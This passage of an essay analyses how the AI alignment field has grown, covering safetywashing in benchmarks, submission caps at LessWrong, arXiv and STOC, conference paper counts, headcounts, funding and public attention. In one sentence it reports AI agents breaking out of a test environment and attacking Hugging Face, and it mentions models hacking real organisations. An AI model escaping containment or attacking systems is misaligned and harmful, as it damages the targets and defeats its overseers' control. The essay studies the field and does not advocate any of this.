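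An obvious objection is that a correlation across models reveals little about a particular safety technique. If researchers apply the technique to one model and change nothing else, model size can't explain any improvement. Ren and colleagues accept that such comparisons are possible but think researchers don't make them reliably enough. Their example is a version of BBQ, a bias benchmark, in which the passage already contains the answer. Its designers included it only as a contrast to the ambiguous questions, but Google DeepMind reported it as a safety result.

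Ren and colleagues also suggest that safetywashing arises because people treat anything from a famous safety team as safety research, companies want to look responsible, and researchers describe capability work as safety work to win grants. All three should become more common as the name becomes more valuable. But the correlations show only that safetywashing is possible, and Ren and colleagues did not count how often it happens.

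*Safetywashing* is itself boundary-work. Ren and colleagues propose to define AI safety as research goals that measurement can separate from capability, and they call alignment theory, the tradition of reasoning from abstract arguments about future AI, "counterproductive". Their measurements do not support that criticism, because if current benchmarks fail to capture the dangers that theorists worry about, the benchmarks may be at fault. But the test did not simply favour the team's own work. Dan Hendrycks, its senior member, had helped to create both ETHICS, which failed the test, and the biosecurity questions, which passed.

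Later work suggests that a single dividing line is harder to draw. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Models that scored higher on a general knowledge test were better at sorting the records overall (a correlation of 0.71) but hardly better at recognising the harmless ones (0.16). So whether R-Judge passes the test that Ren and colleagues proposed depends on which score is used.

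Another flaw in R-Judge's headline score is that a program that always answers "unsafe" can outscore models with some ability to tell safe records from unsafe ones. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of unsafe records that a model catches and the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so the program catches all of them and is right 52.7% of the time, which gives it a score of 2 × 0.527/1.527 = 0.69. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, although all five had some ability to distinguish the records.

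Three of the benchmarks also ranked the same 18 models in different orders. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, came first on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, and last at recognising harmless records in R-Judge. AgentHarm's score does not separate refusing a task from failing at it, so a weak model may look safe because it is incompetent, which is the reverse of safetywashing. Wang and colleagues rightly call their analysis exploratory. They had seen an apparent trade-off between AgentHarm and R-Judge with seven models (−0.64), but it disappeared with 18 (0.02).

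*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and finds that 79% score safety only as pass or fail, ignoring how bad a failure would be. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes that on several benchmarks, more capable agents were easier to attack or more likely to misbehave. This agrees with the negative correlations in the table and means that a field can't assume greater capability will improve every safety score.

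### More people or cheaper papers

Editorials and definitions work slowly, but forums, archives and conferences have to decide what to do with the submissions they receive this month. They may be overloaded because public attention has brought more people into the field, or because AI tools let each person write more.

Suppose 1,000 people in a field each submit one paper a month. Submissions would rise to 3,000 a month if fame tripled the number of people, or if AI tools tripled what each person writes. A limit of two papers per person per month would have no effect in the first case but would remove 1,000 papers in the second. The first case also adds potential reviewers, since the field can eventually ask most of its 3,000 authors to review. In the second, there are still only 1,000 people to read three times as many papers.

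### LessWrong

LessWrong, an online forum where people have discussed AI alignment since long before it was popular, faced these two problems one after the other. A few months after ChatGPT's release, the moderator Raymond Arnold wrote in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* (2023) that many of the newest users had come because they were interested in AI, not because they shared the site's standards of argument. The moderators became stricter about what they accepted from new users. Later that year, they also began to limit how often people could post if other users had rated their recent contributions poorly.

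*Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* (2025) deals with the second problem. It says that an essay copied from a language model will not usually meet the site's standards. Under the policy, people who write with a model's help should check every claim and spend at least a minute on every 50 words, or 20 minutes on a 1,000-word post. Moderators can't measure that time, so they have to judge from the text.

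The 2023 rules most affect people who don't know the forum's habits, including cranks but also experienced engineers who have a good objection and write it in the wrong style. Such an engineer can publish elsewhere and may not try again. The rule on AI writing hardly affects careful authors, except perhaps those who rely on a model to correct their English. The moderators publish rejected posts, so outsiders can look for good ones among them. There is little public evidence on whether discussion improved or how many capable people gave up.

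### arXiv

On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Most researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science post papers on this server before journals review them. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), which announced the limit, calls it a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, reaching 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more thin papers on narrow questions.

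Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, as Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4.4% more than in September, but October has an extra day. Submissions per day rose by only about 1%, compared with the 3% a month that doubling in two years implies. The limit may have slowed growth a little, but one month is too short to tell, and submissions also vary with the academic calendar.

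The limit will probably have a small effect. Most people do not write three papers a month even with AI, and the limit does not stop anyone from submitting one or two bad ones. Co-authors can also take turns submitting, so a group of five could post ten papers a month. But for a capable outsider with one good paper, this is the least harmful of the three sets of rules, because it does not depend on past publications or connections. It mainly delays very productive people, some of whom do excellent work.

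### STOC

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted stricter rules for its 2027 meeting. Its programme committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write a paper on an important problem without understanding it. Each author may submit at most five papers, and each paper needs a video in which an author explains the work. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names. Authors and reviewers may use AI.

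The video requirement is the most interesting of these rules because it tests for understanding, regardless of who wrote the text. Someone who understands a proof can explain it in an afternoon, but anyone who only copied it from a model has to learn it first. The requirement should deter careless authors more than careful ones, whether they are famous or unknown. It may also put off people who speak English poorly or dislike being filmed, and a fluent speaker could rehearse an explanation written by AI. Making names public gives authors a reason to protect their reputations, but reviewers may then trust names they recognise, which would hurt outsiders.

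Submissions rose despite the rules. The two previous meetings had drawn about 800 submissions, while the conference's public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November 2026. AI had also solved many open problems in the field that year, so there may have been more results to report. The count doesn't show how many people the video requirement discouraged, or whether reviewers found it useful.

Some theorists want to reduce the reward for publishing many papers, in a proposal Lance Fortnow describes in *How Will We Judge?* (2026). Hiring committees would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, alongside any earlier ones, and would test how well the candidate understands them. A newcomer with three good papers would then be at no disadvantage against a rival with thirty. But authors who ignore the proposal would still benefit from a long list of papers wherever committees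 still count them.

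## How fast AI alignment research has grown, and where the newcomers come from

Many alignment researchers publish at the machine-learning conferences that have begun to limit submissions. The papers those conferences accept are the most consistent record of the field's growth, but they cover AI safety more broadly and contain little information about who wrote them.

### Safety papers at three conferences

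In 2026 researchers classified all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences, had accepted since 2019. They used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to sort the papers by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The model then assigned each safety paper one of 17 topics and scored how central safety was to the paper on a seven-point scale.

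| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The number of safety papers rose 111-fold, from 9 to 999. Part of the rise comes from the growth of the conferences, which accepted 4.4 times as many papers in 2026 as in 2019, even without NeurIPS. The rest comes from safety's share of the papers, which grew 25-fold:

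4.4 × 25 ≈ 111.

If the share of safety papers had stayed at its 2019 level, the 2026 conferences would have accepted about 40 of them. On a logarithmic scale, where the two factors add instead of multiplying, the increase in share accounts for about 68% of the growth and the increase in conference size for 32%.

The 111-fold figure is less precise than it looks because the starting number is so small. If the language model had found 18 safety papers in 2019 instead of 9, the rise would have been 56-fold. Starting from the 48 papers of 2022 gives a steadier estimate, a 21-fold rise in four years. Over that period the conferences grew 2.4-fold, and safety's share of their papers grew 8.7-fold.

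The 2026 total will also rise when it includes NeurIPS, which received 30,709 submissions this year. If NeurIPS accepted a quarter of them and safety papers had the same share as at the other two conferences, it would add about 640 safety papers, bringing the total to more than 1,600.

Since 2023 the share has risen by roughly two percentage points a year (2.6, 1.9 and 2.3). Its proportional growth has slowed, from a factor of 2.7 in 2024 to 1.4 in 2026. With only three years of data, we can't tell whether this is the start of the plateau on Price's S-curve or whether the share will keep climbing by about two points a year for a long time.

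### Could the classifier have created the growth?

A language model that classifies papers using only their titles and abstracts will make mistakes, particularly near the boundaries with explainability, truthfulness and fairness. The researchers adjusted the model's instructions until the results seemed reasonable to them. They don't score how much a paper matters for the worst risks, so a narrow paper with some relevance to safety counts as much as a central one.

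However, mistakes at a constant rate would hide some of the growth. If the model wrongly put 0.2% of the other papers into the safety class every year, it would add about 5 papers in 2019 and 22 in 2026. The true counts would then be about 4 and 977, and the true rise would be larger than 111-fold.

A more serious worry is that the share of safety papers could have risen because researchers changed how they describe their work. If relabelling explained the whole rise, the 2019 conferences would have contained about 225 papers that would count as safety today, of which the model classified only 9 as safety. This is hard to believe, because many recent papers study chatbots that did not exist in 2019. Robustness to hostile inputs, the most obvious candidate for relabelling, makes up only 298 of the 2,328 safety papers, or 13%.

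Silva and Oduro's separate classification of ten conferences agrees with this one to within 0.3 percentage points in both 2020 and 2025, even though they put much of the robustness work in a different category. Both classifications would still overstate the growth if authors everywhere had started adding a sentence about safety to their abstracts.

Relabelling may account for more of the apparent growth in researchers than in papers. A researcher who spent years fooling image classifiers with altered pictures may now fool chatbots with altered prompts. The paper is new and belongs in the count, but its author has hardly changed fields. The dataset doesn't include authors' earlier work, so it can't show how common this is.

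### Papers from outside the safety organisations

The same researchers searched the full text of the safety papers, including affiliations and acknowledgements, for a list of dedicated safety organisations, training programmes and funders among them. A language model checked whether each match indicated a real connection or was only a passing mention.

In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a connection to one of these organisations. In 2026, 150 (16%) of the 954 papers that the researchers could retrieve had one. The number of papers with no detected connection rose from 4 to 804, which accounts for 85% of the overall increase.

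The researchers estimate that the search misses perhaps a tenth of the connections, and they could not retrieve 45 of the 2026 papers. Even if the organisations contributed to all 45 and the search missed a tenth of the other connections, their share would be only 21%. MATS, the fellowship programme, led more papers than any other organisation over the eight years, but its 48 papers were only about 2% of the total. Mila, a research institute in Montreal, and Google DeepMind followed closely.

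Counting conference papers probably overstates how much of the field is outside the safety organisations. A doctoral student in machine learning needs conference papers to get a job, while a safety institute can publish its results in a report or a blog post, which this count excludes. Some of the field's older members rarely submit to conferences.

Still, most of the people who write safety papers for the main conferences now seem to work without visible help from the organisations that built the field. They did not need a fellowship or a specialist funder to start. In this they resemble the researchers drawn to prizewinning topics, who already had salaries and laboratories. So the screening by MATS and similar programmes applies to only a minority of the field's published work. For most of the rest, conference reviewers may be the first to screen the work as safety research, and they judge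 the paper, not the author's reasons for writing it.

### Counting people instead of papers

The headcount that gives about 600 technical workers for 2025 also covers governance, policy and advocacy, and it has an earlier version for comparison.

| | 2022 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical full-time workers | about 300 | about 600 | 2-fold |
| Non-technical full-time workers | about 100 | about 500 | 5-fold |
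| All full-time workers | about 400 | about 1,100 | 2.75-fold |
| Safety papers at the three conferences | 48 | 744 | 15.5-fold |

More than half of the additional workers were in non-technical jobs, and few of them write machine-learning papers. Dividing the number of papers by the number of technical workers gives 0.16 papers per worker in 2022 and 1.24 in 2025. The headcount covers only staff at known safety organisations, while the paper count includes anyone whose work fits the definition, so this rise doesn't show that safety researchers became eight times as productive. Dividing only the 150 connected papers from 2026 by the 600 workers of 2025 gives 0.25 papers per worker.

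Other differences widen the gap. A professor who spends a fifth of the week on safety counts as at most a fifth of a full-time worker, and is probably missing from the headcount altogether, but may co-author several papers a year with different students. The conferences accepted 2.45 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022. AI tools also made each paper quicker to write.

The headcount also has faults. It includes 10 people at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, but an academic there counted about 18 and said that many Chinese groups were missing. It includes 25 at a Cambridge centre, where one member thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant to the most advanced AI. Some of the apparent growth may also come from better searching. Extending the trend from the earlier version gave 484 technical workers for 2025, but the new list had 620, and its compiler was still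 adding organisations that readers suggested.

Later estimates are higher but use looser definitions. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* estimates that 1,100 to a few thousand people work on existential risks from AI. In October 2026, a BlueDot Impact podcast put the number working full-time "on trying to make AI go well" at two to three thousand. That phrase could cover many people whom the 2025 headcount of 1,100 leaves out, so the two figures may not be comparable. If they were, the field would have grown by about 80% to 170% in a year.

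Training programmes that give each learner more attention have grown more slowly. MATS's *Summer 2022* describes a first full-scale programme with 31 fellows and 7 mentors. By summer 2026, MATS was placing about 120 fellows, roughly four times as many, with about 100 mentors. Introductory courses can expand much faster, and far more people have taken one than hold a job in the field. The history on BlueDot Impact's website lists 400 participants on its first AI safety course in 2022, 900 people trained in 2023, 3,500 in 2024 and more than 10,000 by 2026. The last figure looks like a running total, and some of these people studied biosecurity or governance.

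### How the growth lines up with public events

The conferences accept papers months after authors write them. ICLR usually takes submissions in the autumn before its meeting, ICML in January and NeurIPS in May. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, after the ICLR 2023 deadline and only two months before ICML's. At the end of May 2023, after the NeurIPS deadline, hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The first year in which every author could have responded to both events was therefore 2024, when safety's share rose from 1.5% to 4.2%.

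The timing is consistent with an effect of public attention, but several other things changed in the same months, and the table has only eight data points. The growth also continued steadily through years when the public paid less attention. In May 2024 Jan Leike, a leader of OpenAI's alignment work, resigned, warning that safety had taken second place to products. His post drew 6.1 million views, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million views in its first two days. Neither resignation visibly changed the yearly figures, and Sharma's came too late to affect any paper counted in them.

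Then, on 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic. In a post, Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The post had more than 100 million views within 24 hours (Thompson, 2026, *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*). By 10 September it had 159 million (Newton, 2026, *The AI safety vibe shift*), 26 times as many as Leike's. A reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, had 41 million. Hubinger agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

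View counts are a rough measure of public attention, because one person can account for several views and the counts miss attention from other sources. There is no comparable figure for Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google in May 2023, because he gave the warning in an interview with *The New York Times*. But the difference between 6 million and 159 million views is too large to result from how views are counted. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, also describe a surge in public attention in the following days, which grew further when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown.

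The warning was old. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* points out that Hinton had already put the risk of extinction at 10% to 20%, and Newton notes that Hubinger had been saying similar things since at least 2022. The episode is useful for studying attention because a large audience heard, on a known date, what people in the field had believed for years. In this way it is a little like a prize for work that specialists already knew.

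Earlier events, however, make it hard to isolate the effect of Coxon's post. In the summer, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed a letter about pacing development. Lichtenberg adds that Americans had turned against data centres earlier in the year, so the audience was ready to hear bad news about AI. A computer scientist who decided in September to work on alignment may have been moved by the attack and seen Coxon's post afterwards.

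Lichtenberg also discusses the *availability cascade*, a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein for when people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and so repeat it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so we can infer little from Coxon's audience about whether the warning was right. Some of the people the warning brings into the field may know only that everyone is talking about it.

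None of the papers in the table can reflect this episode, because ICML 2026 closed to submissions more than seven months before Coxon resigned. The 25-fold rise in safety's share therefore came before the largest burst of public attention the field has had.

### Money, jobs and models to study

Funding is the most popular rival explanation. By July 2023, the foundation Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars preparing people to work on the dangers of AI, according to *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (Anchorage Daily News, 2023). The money paid for think tanks, YouTube channels, prizes, scholarships and a fellowship of up to $80,000 a year for student leaders. The foundation gave more than $1.5 million to launch a Stanford initiative that supports student research and hosts a yearly conference. It had also helped support dozens of university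 clubs in the previous year.

That spending must have brought some people in, but few of the papers acknowledge it. About 5% of them (120) acknowledge Open Philanthropy, ten times as many as acknowledge any other philanthropic funder. The acknowledgements understate the influence of this funding, because a student who first heard about alignment at a club in 2022 and now works in an ordinary university laboratory has no reason to thank the club's funder in a paper. The search also covers only funders on the list of safety organisations, so it can't show whether general research grants grew.

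Money and attention also reinforced each other. Some of the foundation's grants paid for publicity, so a person who saw a video about AI risk and then joined a club would be responding to both the funding and the publicity. BlueDot Impact began running courses every month in 2025, the same year it raised $25 million. More people may have taken its courses because demand grew or because there were more places.

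Jobs at AI companies probably affect who enters the field more than the number of people who hold them would suggest. Google DeepMind's researchers appear on 107 safety papers, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51. That is at most 232 papers, or 10% of the total, since some may be counted twice. But thousands of doctoral students would like to work at one of these companies, and a safety paper is a way to get noticed. Like the undergraduates who followed star firms, they respond to a reward that most of them won't get. The dataset can't show how many authors were looking for a job.

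More people are studying AI. In Britain, for example, the number of students on AI degrees has trebled since 2019–20, according to Times Higher Education's *'Flexibility needed' to keep AI degrees relevant as demand soars*. The larger supply of trained people helps to explain why the conferences grew, but it can't explain much of the rise in the share of their papers that concern safety.

I find the arrival of usable language models the most convincing explanation for the jump in 2024, though its effect is hard to separate from that of public attention. Before 2022, a university group that wanted to study whether an AI system would deceive its users had few systems worth testing. Within a year or so, it could experiment on a capable chatbot for a few dollars, or download a model and study its internal workings. In Fujimura's terms, alignment had become doable. Like the students who learned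 to read DNA from a manual, newcomers could now get publishable results without years of training from an insider.

To see how much this could explain, suppose that one in eight papers about language models always deals with safety, and no other paper does. If papers about language models grow from 8% of a conference's papers to 64%, safety's share rises from 1% to 8%, even though researchers are no more worried than before. Somebody could test this by calculating safety's share of language-model papers each year. If that share stayed flat, most of the growth would come from the shift to studying language models. If it rose, something else must have drawn people towards safety in particular.

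This explanation also fits the fact that most of the papers come from outside the safety organisations, since anyone with a computer can now do the experiments. But ChatGPT was a news story as well as a research tool. A professor who had never thought about alignment heard about chatbots, complaints about their behaviour and a cheap way to investigate them in the same few months. It may be impossible to attribute much of the growth to attention or the technology separately, because either alone would have produced fewer papers.

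### What has happened since September 2026

The timing of Coxon's post makes its effect on applications hard to measure. MATS had closed applications for its winter fellowship two days earlier, on 6 September. According to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), many winter programmes had closed by October, since most take applications only once or twice a year. People who became interested in September may have found nothing open except a form for registering interest.

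Organisations have begun to respond before the application figures can show a change. In October the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* announced a new introductory course. The same month, Geller (2026) reported in *As frontier models go rogue, colleges beef up AI cybersecurity education* that student interest in AI safety was surging and that courses and certificates were appearing across the United States. Geller links the demand to incidents in which AI models hacked real organisations. Most of these programmes teach people to protect AI systems from attack, so their graduates may go into corporate security rather than alignment research.

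Anthropic (2026) opened a residency for professors in quantitative subjects, founders of technical companies and senior engineers who want to move into AI safety full-time. Residents need no background in machine learning. They work with a mentor for six weeks to six months and are paid at a rate equivalent to $350,000 to $500,000 a year. MATS, by comparison, pays its fellows $6,400 a month, or about $77,000 a year, plus housing, meals and travel.

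Anthropic says it runs the residency because, as AI models improve, research depends more on setting an agenda and judging what is worth doing, which senior scientists from other fields already know how to do. It doesn't present the residency as a response to the publicity. The high pay fits the evidence from medical research that established scientists are expensive to move. The residency also gives each newcomer an experienced partner, as Luria was for Delbrück, though six months is a short time to learn a new field.

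There is still little evidence about how public attention leads people to enter the field, and the clearest case came before September. *Learnings from a 'viral' Linkedin post* describes a former Google employee's appeal in May 2026 to people who had lost their jobs. The post brought 27 calls in the first 24 hours. After 12 days, helped by advertising that BlueDot Impact paid for, it had been displayed 118,000 times. BlueDot later traced five course applications to it, or about 4 per 100,000 displays, even though the post told a suitable audience what to do next. Coxon's post reached far more people but did not ask them to apply for anything, so its rate was presumably much lower.

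Even in a well-known field, a programme can attract few applicants. *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch* (keesbrinkmans, 2026) describes the launch of a two-week course in San Francisco for people who want to found safety organisations. The organisers announced it everywhere they could and expected a lot of interest, but in two days they got five sign-ups, three of which were spam. After several days of active recruiting, they had filled 30 places and were turning good people away. Few people can travel to San Francisco at a week's notice, so the slow start is weak evidence about general interest in alignment. But it does show that organisers may still have to find suitable people one by one, even three months after the field was front-page news.

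Even a clear rise in applications would be hard to attribute to Coxon. On 3 September, five days before the post, the careers charity 80,000 Hours began offering AI-run advice to anyone, with no application needed (Addison, Luca and Cheng, 2026, *AI Uplift for Careers (Free 80,000 Hours Career advising without an application)*). The charity had already decided to concentrate on AI during 2025 (80,000 Hours, 2025), so it was sending more people towards the field well before the publicity.

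Applications are also rising in fields that have received little public attention. The European Union's postdoctoral fellowships, which cover every subject, received a record 21,627 applications by the 9 September deadline, 26.7% more than the year before. The programme expects to fund about 1,600 of them (Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions, *MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships 2026 receives record number of 21,627 applications*, 2026). Almost all the applicants must have started their applications before Coxon resigned. A similar increase in applications to a safety fellowship this winter would therefore be weak evidence that the news had attracted applicants.

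Worse prospects elsewhere may also push people towards alignment, because they have less to give up by switching. Someone with only a moderate interest in alignment may now decide to join. In October 2026 Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff published a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs in mathematics. About 70% said that their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months, as AI systems solved a series of famous problems. Young mathematicians have the training that theoretical alignment research needs, but the survey doesn't show how many plan to move into it.

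Computing students had begun to worry about jobs earlier. A report that Slashdot summarised found that undergraduate enrolment had fallen at 62% of American computing programmes in a single autumn, partly because of this worry, while interest in AI degrees was soaring. Some students have probably moved from ordinary computer science to AI. That would give alignment research more potential recruits even if nobody had become more concerned about AI's risks.

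The MATS Residency, which is separate from the fellowship, may offer the best chance of distinguishing these causes. It accepted applications from 25 August to 31 October, both before and after the post. If MATS published the number of applications started each day, a jump on 9 September would point to the publicity. A rise among mathematicians after 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated mathematical results, would suggest worry about their careers. Applications tend to surge just before a deadline, so MATS would have to compare the pattern with earlier rounds. It could also ask applicants when they first thought of applying.

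## What newcomers to alignment want, study and believe

The date someone applied may help explain what drew them to alignment research, but not what they believe or which problems they study. Early newcomers got many of their beliefs and research problems from a small community with unusual opinions about the future of AI. Most of the field's recent papers come from people outside that community's organisations, who may have learned different beliefs and chosen different problems.

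### The community that early newcomers joined

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, describes how the AI safety community recruited people and developed its ideas. The community grew out of overlapping groups from the early 2000s onward. Some members were interested in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. Others believed in longtermism, the view that the distant future matters a great deal morally, or worried about human extinction. Ahmed and colleagues argue that these groups had merged into a single "epistemic community" with its own values and ways of producing knowledge.

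They illustrate this with an imagined computer science student who joins a university club to discuss the ethics of technology. The club reads *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about machines more intelligent than people. The student starts following online forums, decides to work on the risks of AI, and takes a job at a company that builds language models. Eventually the student notices that the community that shaped these choices is also influencing journalists and policymakers.

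Ahmed and colleagues studied four of the community's activities: career advice and web forums, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforced each other. For example, an adviser might send a student to a forum, where the student reads forecasts that make the problem look urgent. Research papers then give the student questions that a beginner can work on, and a prize may pay for the attempt. Along the way, the student learns which arguments the community finds convincing.

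Forecasts can affect the kind of research people do. *Big Picture AI Safety*, an interview study from 2023 and 2024, lists several estimates of when AI would match people at nearly all paid mental work. The median in a survey of 1,714 people by the research group AI Impacts was 2047, while 154 forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus gave 2031. These figures are old, and the questions may have been worded differently. But a student could reasonably start a six-year doctorate if they believed the survey, and might not if they believed Metaculus. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, similarly says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that someone who expects AI to take off within two years may feel there is no time to write papers.

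The study by Ahmed and colleagues describes the community, but it can't show how many researchers came in through forums or prizes, or whether the community's habits made its beliefs less accurate. Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where the team worked, announced a talk on a companion project about how alignment researchers do their work, which should be more relevant to the second question.

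Critics of AI safety have used the study to explain where current ideas about AI came from. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* says that the culture described in the study drives much of today's research and policymaking. But the same essay traces the fear of machines escaping human control to a 1960 article by Norbert Wiener, published some forty years before the community existed. So people can share the concern without having absorbed the culture. And even if everyone who fears AI had learned that fear on a forum, it could still be justified.

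### Replies from inside the field

When someone shared the paper's abstract on LessWrong, the short discussion was about how hard it was to read. Comments by people in the field about their own community are more informative.

*Big Picture AI Safety* asked 17 AI safety experts what mistakes the community had made. They did not agree, but several of the most common answers were criticisms an outsider might make: the community relied too much on theoretical arguments, was too insular and had too little independent thought.

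The interviews are also evidence against a single coherent community. Seven of the experts accepted, to some degree, the standard story in which an AI system with the wrong goals takes control of the world, while two explicitly rejected it. Some worried more about extreme inequality or a gradual loss of human influence. The interviewer concluded that the field was more divided than outsiders might think. However, the interviewer had chosen people partly for their variety of opinion, and nobody was available from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where much of the early thinking took place. A community can also share methods while disagreeing about the answers, as particle physicists did when they had 45 competing descriptions of the proton.

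A more specific criticism appears in a forum discussion started by guneyulasturker, who was planning to found an organisation to help the field of AI welfare grow and wanted to avoid repeating AI safety's mistakes. One commenter wrote that AI safety researchers assume, almost as dogma, that any very capable AI will be something like an animal. Animals descend from ancestors that had to survive to reproduce, and nothing similar has shaped AI systems. Even the theorists' abstract "rational agent" began as an idealised human. The commenter thinks AI safety researchers have therefore neglected other ways of organising intelligence, some of which might be safer.

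This argument is about AI, so a survey of the community can't settle it. But the argument does identify a belief that newcomers might pick up without noticing, because it is built into the standard vocabulary of agents and goals.

### Why early and recent entrants are hard to compare

People who joined the field used to lose the respect of their colleagues. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. She now calls AI safety a very hot topic, with no shortage of students.

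Joining the field used to lower a person's status and now raises it, so by the entry rule, recent entrants should on average care less about the problem itself. But early members had social rewards too. Transformer describes researchers in London and the San Francisco Bay Area who work, live and socialise almost entirely with one another. A student who lost some standing in a computer science department could gain friends, a partner and a job. Some early members may have joined for these rewards and come to care about the problem later, or not at all.

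A survey of alignment researchers, such as the one AE Studio ran in 2024, could test whether recent entrants differ from early ones. If the survey is done only once, it needs to record when people joined. Even then, the comparison may mislead, because some early entrants will have left the field.

Suppose that 100 people joined the field in 2018 and another 100 in 2025, and that half of each group cared deeply about the problem. By 2026, 40 of the 50 early entrants who cared deeply are still in the field, but only 10 of the other 50 are. If all the recent entrants are still there, a survey will find that 80% of the remaining early entrants care deeply and only 50% of the recent ones do, although the two groups cared equally when they joined. To avoid this misleading comparison, researchers would have to survey each cohort on arrival and then follow it over time.

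The interviews in *Big Picture AI Safety* can't fill the gap. The interviewer looked for senior people, all of whom already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and did not group them by when they joined the field. The risk-ranking question MATS asked its applicants is closer to what is needed because programmes could ask it every year, but applicants know which answers will look good.

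Career records could provide indirect evidence about newcomers' motivation. *Where do AI safety fellows go?* introduces a dataset of more than 600 people who completed fellowships, and suggests using it to find out how many still work in AI safety one, two or three years later. If people who joined after the field became famous left sooner, that would be consistent with weaker motivation, as it was among the Ugandan health promoters, but also with a shortage of jobs.

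Any comparison should also separate two kinds of new alignment researcher, because an average of the two would describe neither very well. In a discussion of *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers*, a commenter describes the usual route through the field's own programmes. A student takes an introductory course and applies to the paid fellowships. If rejected, the student gains experience in an unpaid programme such as SPAR and then applies again. This student has probably met most of the arguments that Ahmed's imagined student met, but in a syllabus instead of a book club. A doctoral student who starts to study chatbots because a supervisor suggested it may never have met those arguments.

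### From adversarial robustness to interpretability

The evidence about what people study is better. The researchers who classified the papers at the three main machine-learning conferences sorted the 2,328 safety papers into 17 topics, ten of which are in the table.

| Topic | What researchers study | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | What happens inside a model | 657 | 28.2% |
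| Alignment training | How to train models to behave as intended | 457 | 19.6% |
| Adversarial robustness | How to withstand inputs designed to cause failure | 298 | 12.8% |
| Red-teaming | How to find ways of making a model misbehave | 286 | 12.3% |
| Safeguards | How to block harmful uses and outputs | 199 | 8.5% |
| Scalable oversight | How to supervise AI on work that people can't easily check | 164 | 7.0% |
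| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Whether a model could help to cause serious harm | 55 | 2.4% |
| Scheming and deception | Whether models hide their aims or mislead people | 34 | 1.5% |
| Agent foundations | What it means, mathematically, to have goals and act on them | 27 | 1.2% |
| Control | How to use a model safely even if it can't be trusted | 9 | 0.4% |

About 91% of these papers date from 2024 or later, so the totals mostly describe the recent field. Adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Robustness research also grew, but more slowly. The conferences accepted only 114 safety papers of any kind from 2019 to 2022, so at least 184 of the 298 robustness papers appeared after that.

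Some of this growth may be relabelling. The classification puts "explainability" in a separate category from AI safety. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) point out in their review of earlier research, *AI Safety for Everyone*, that researchers were developing interpretability methods under the name "explainable AI" long before "mechanistic interpretability" became a popular term. A 2019 paper on which parts of an image a classifier relies on might fall outside the safety count, while a 2025 paper on much the same question about a chatbot falls inside it. Adding the two categories for each year would show how much of the rise remains.

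The change of topic also does little to show that newcomers pulled the field away from what its older members wanted. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, the three research directions that excited the experts most were mechanistic interpretability, governance, and evaluations that test a model only from the outside, so newcomers who took up interpretability were following the field's leaders.

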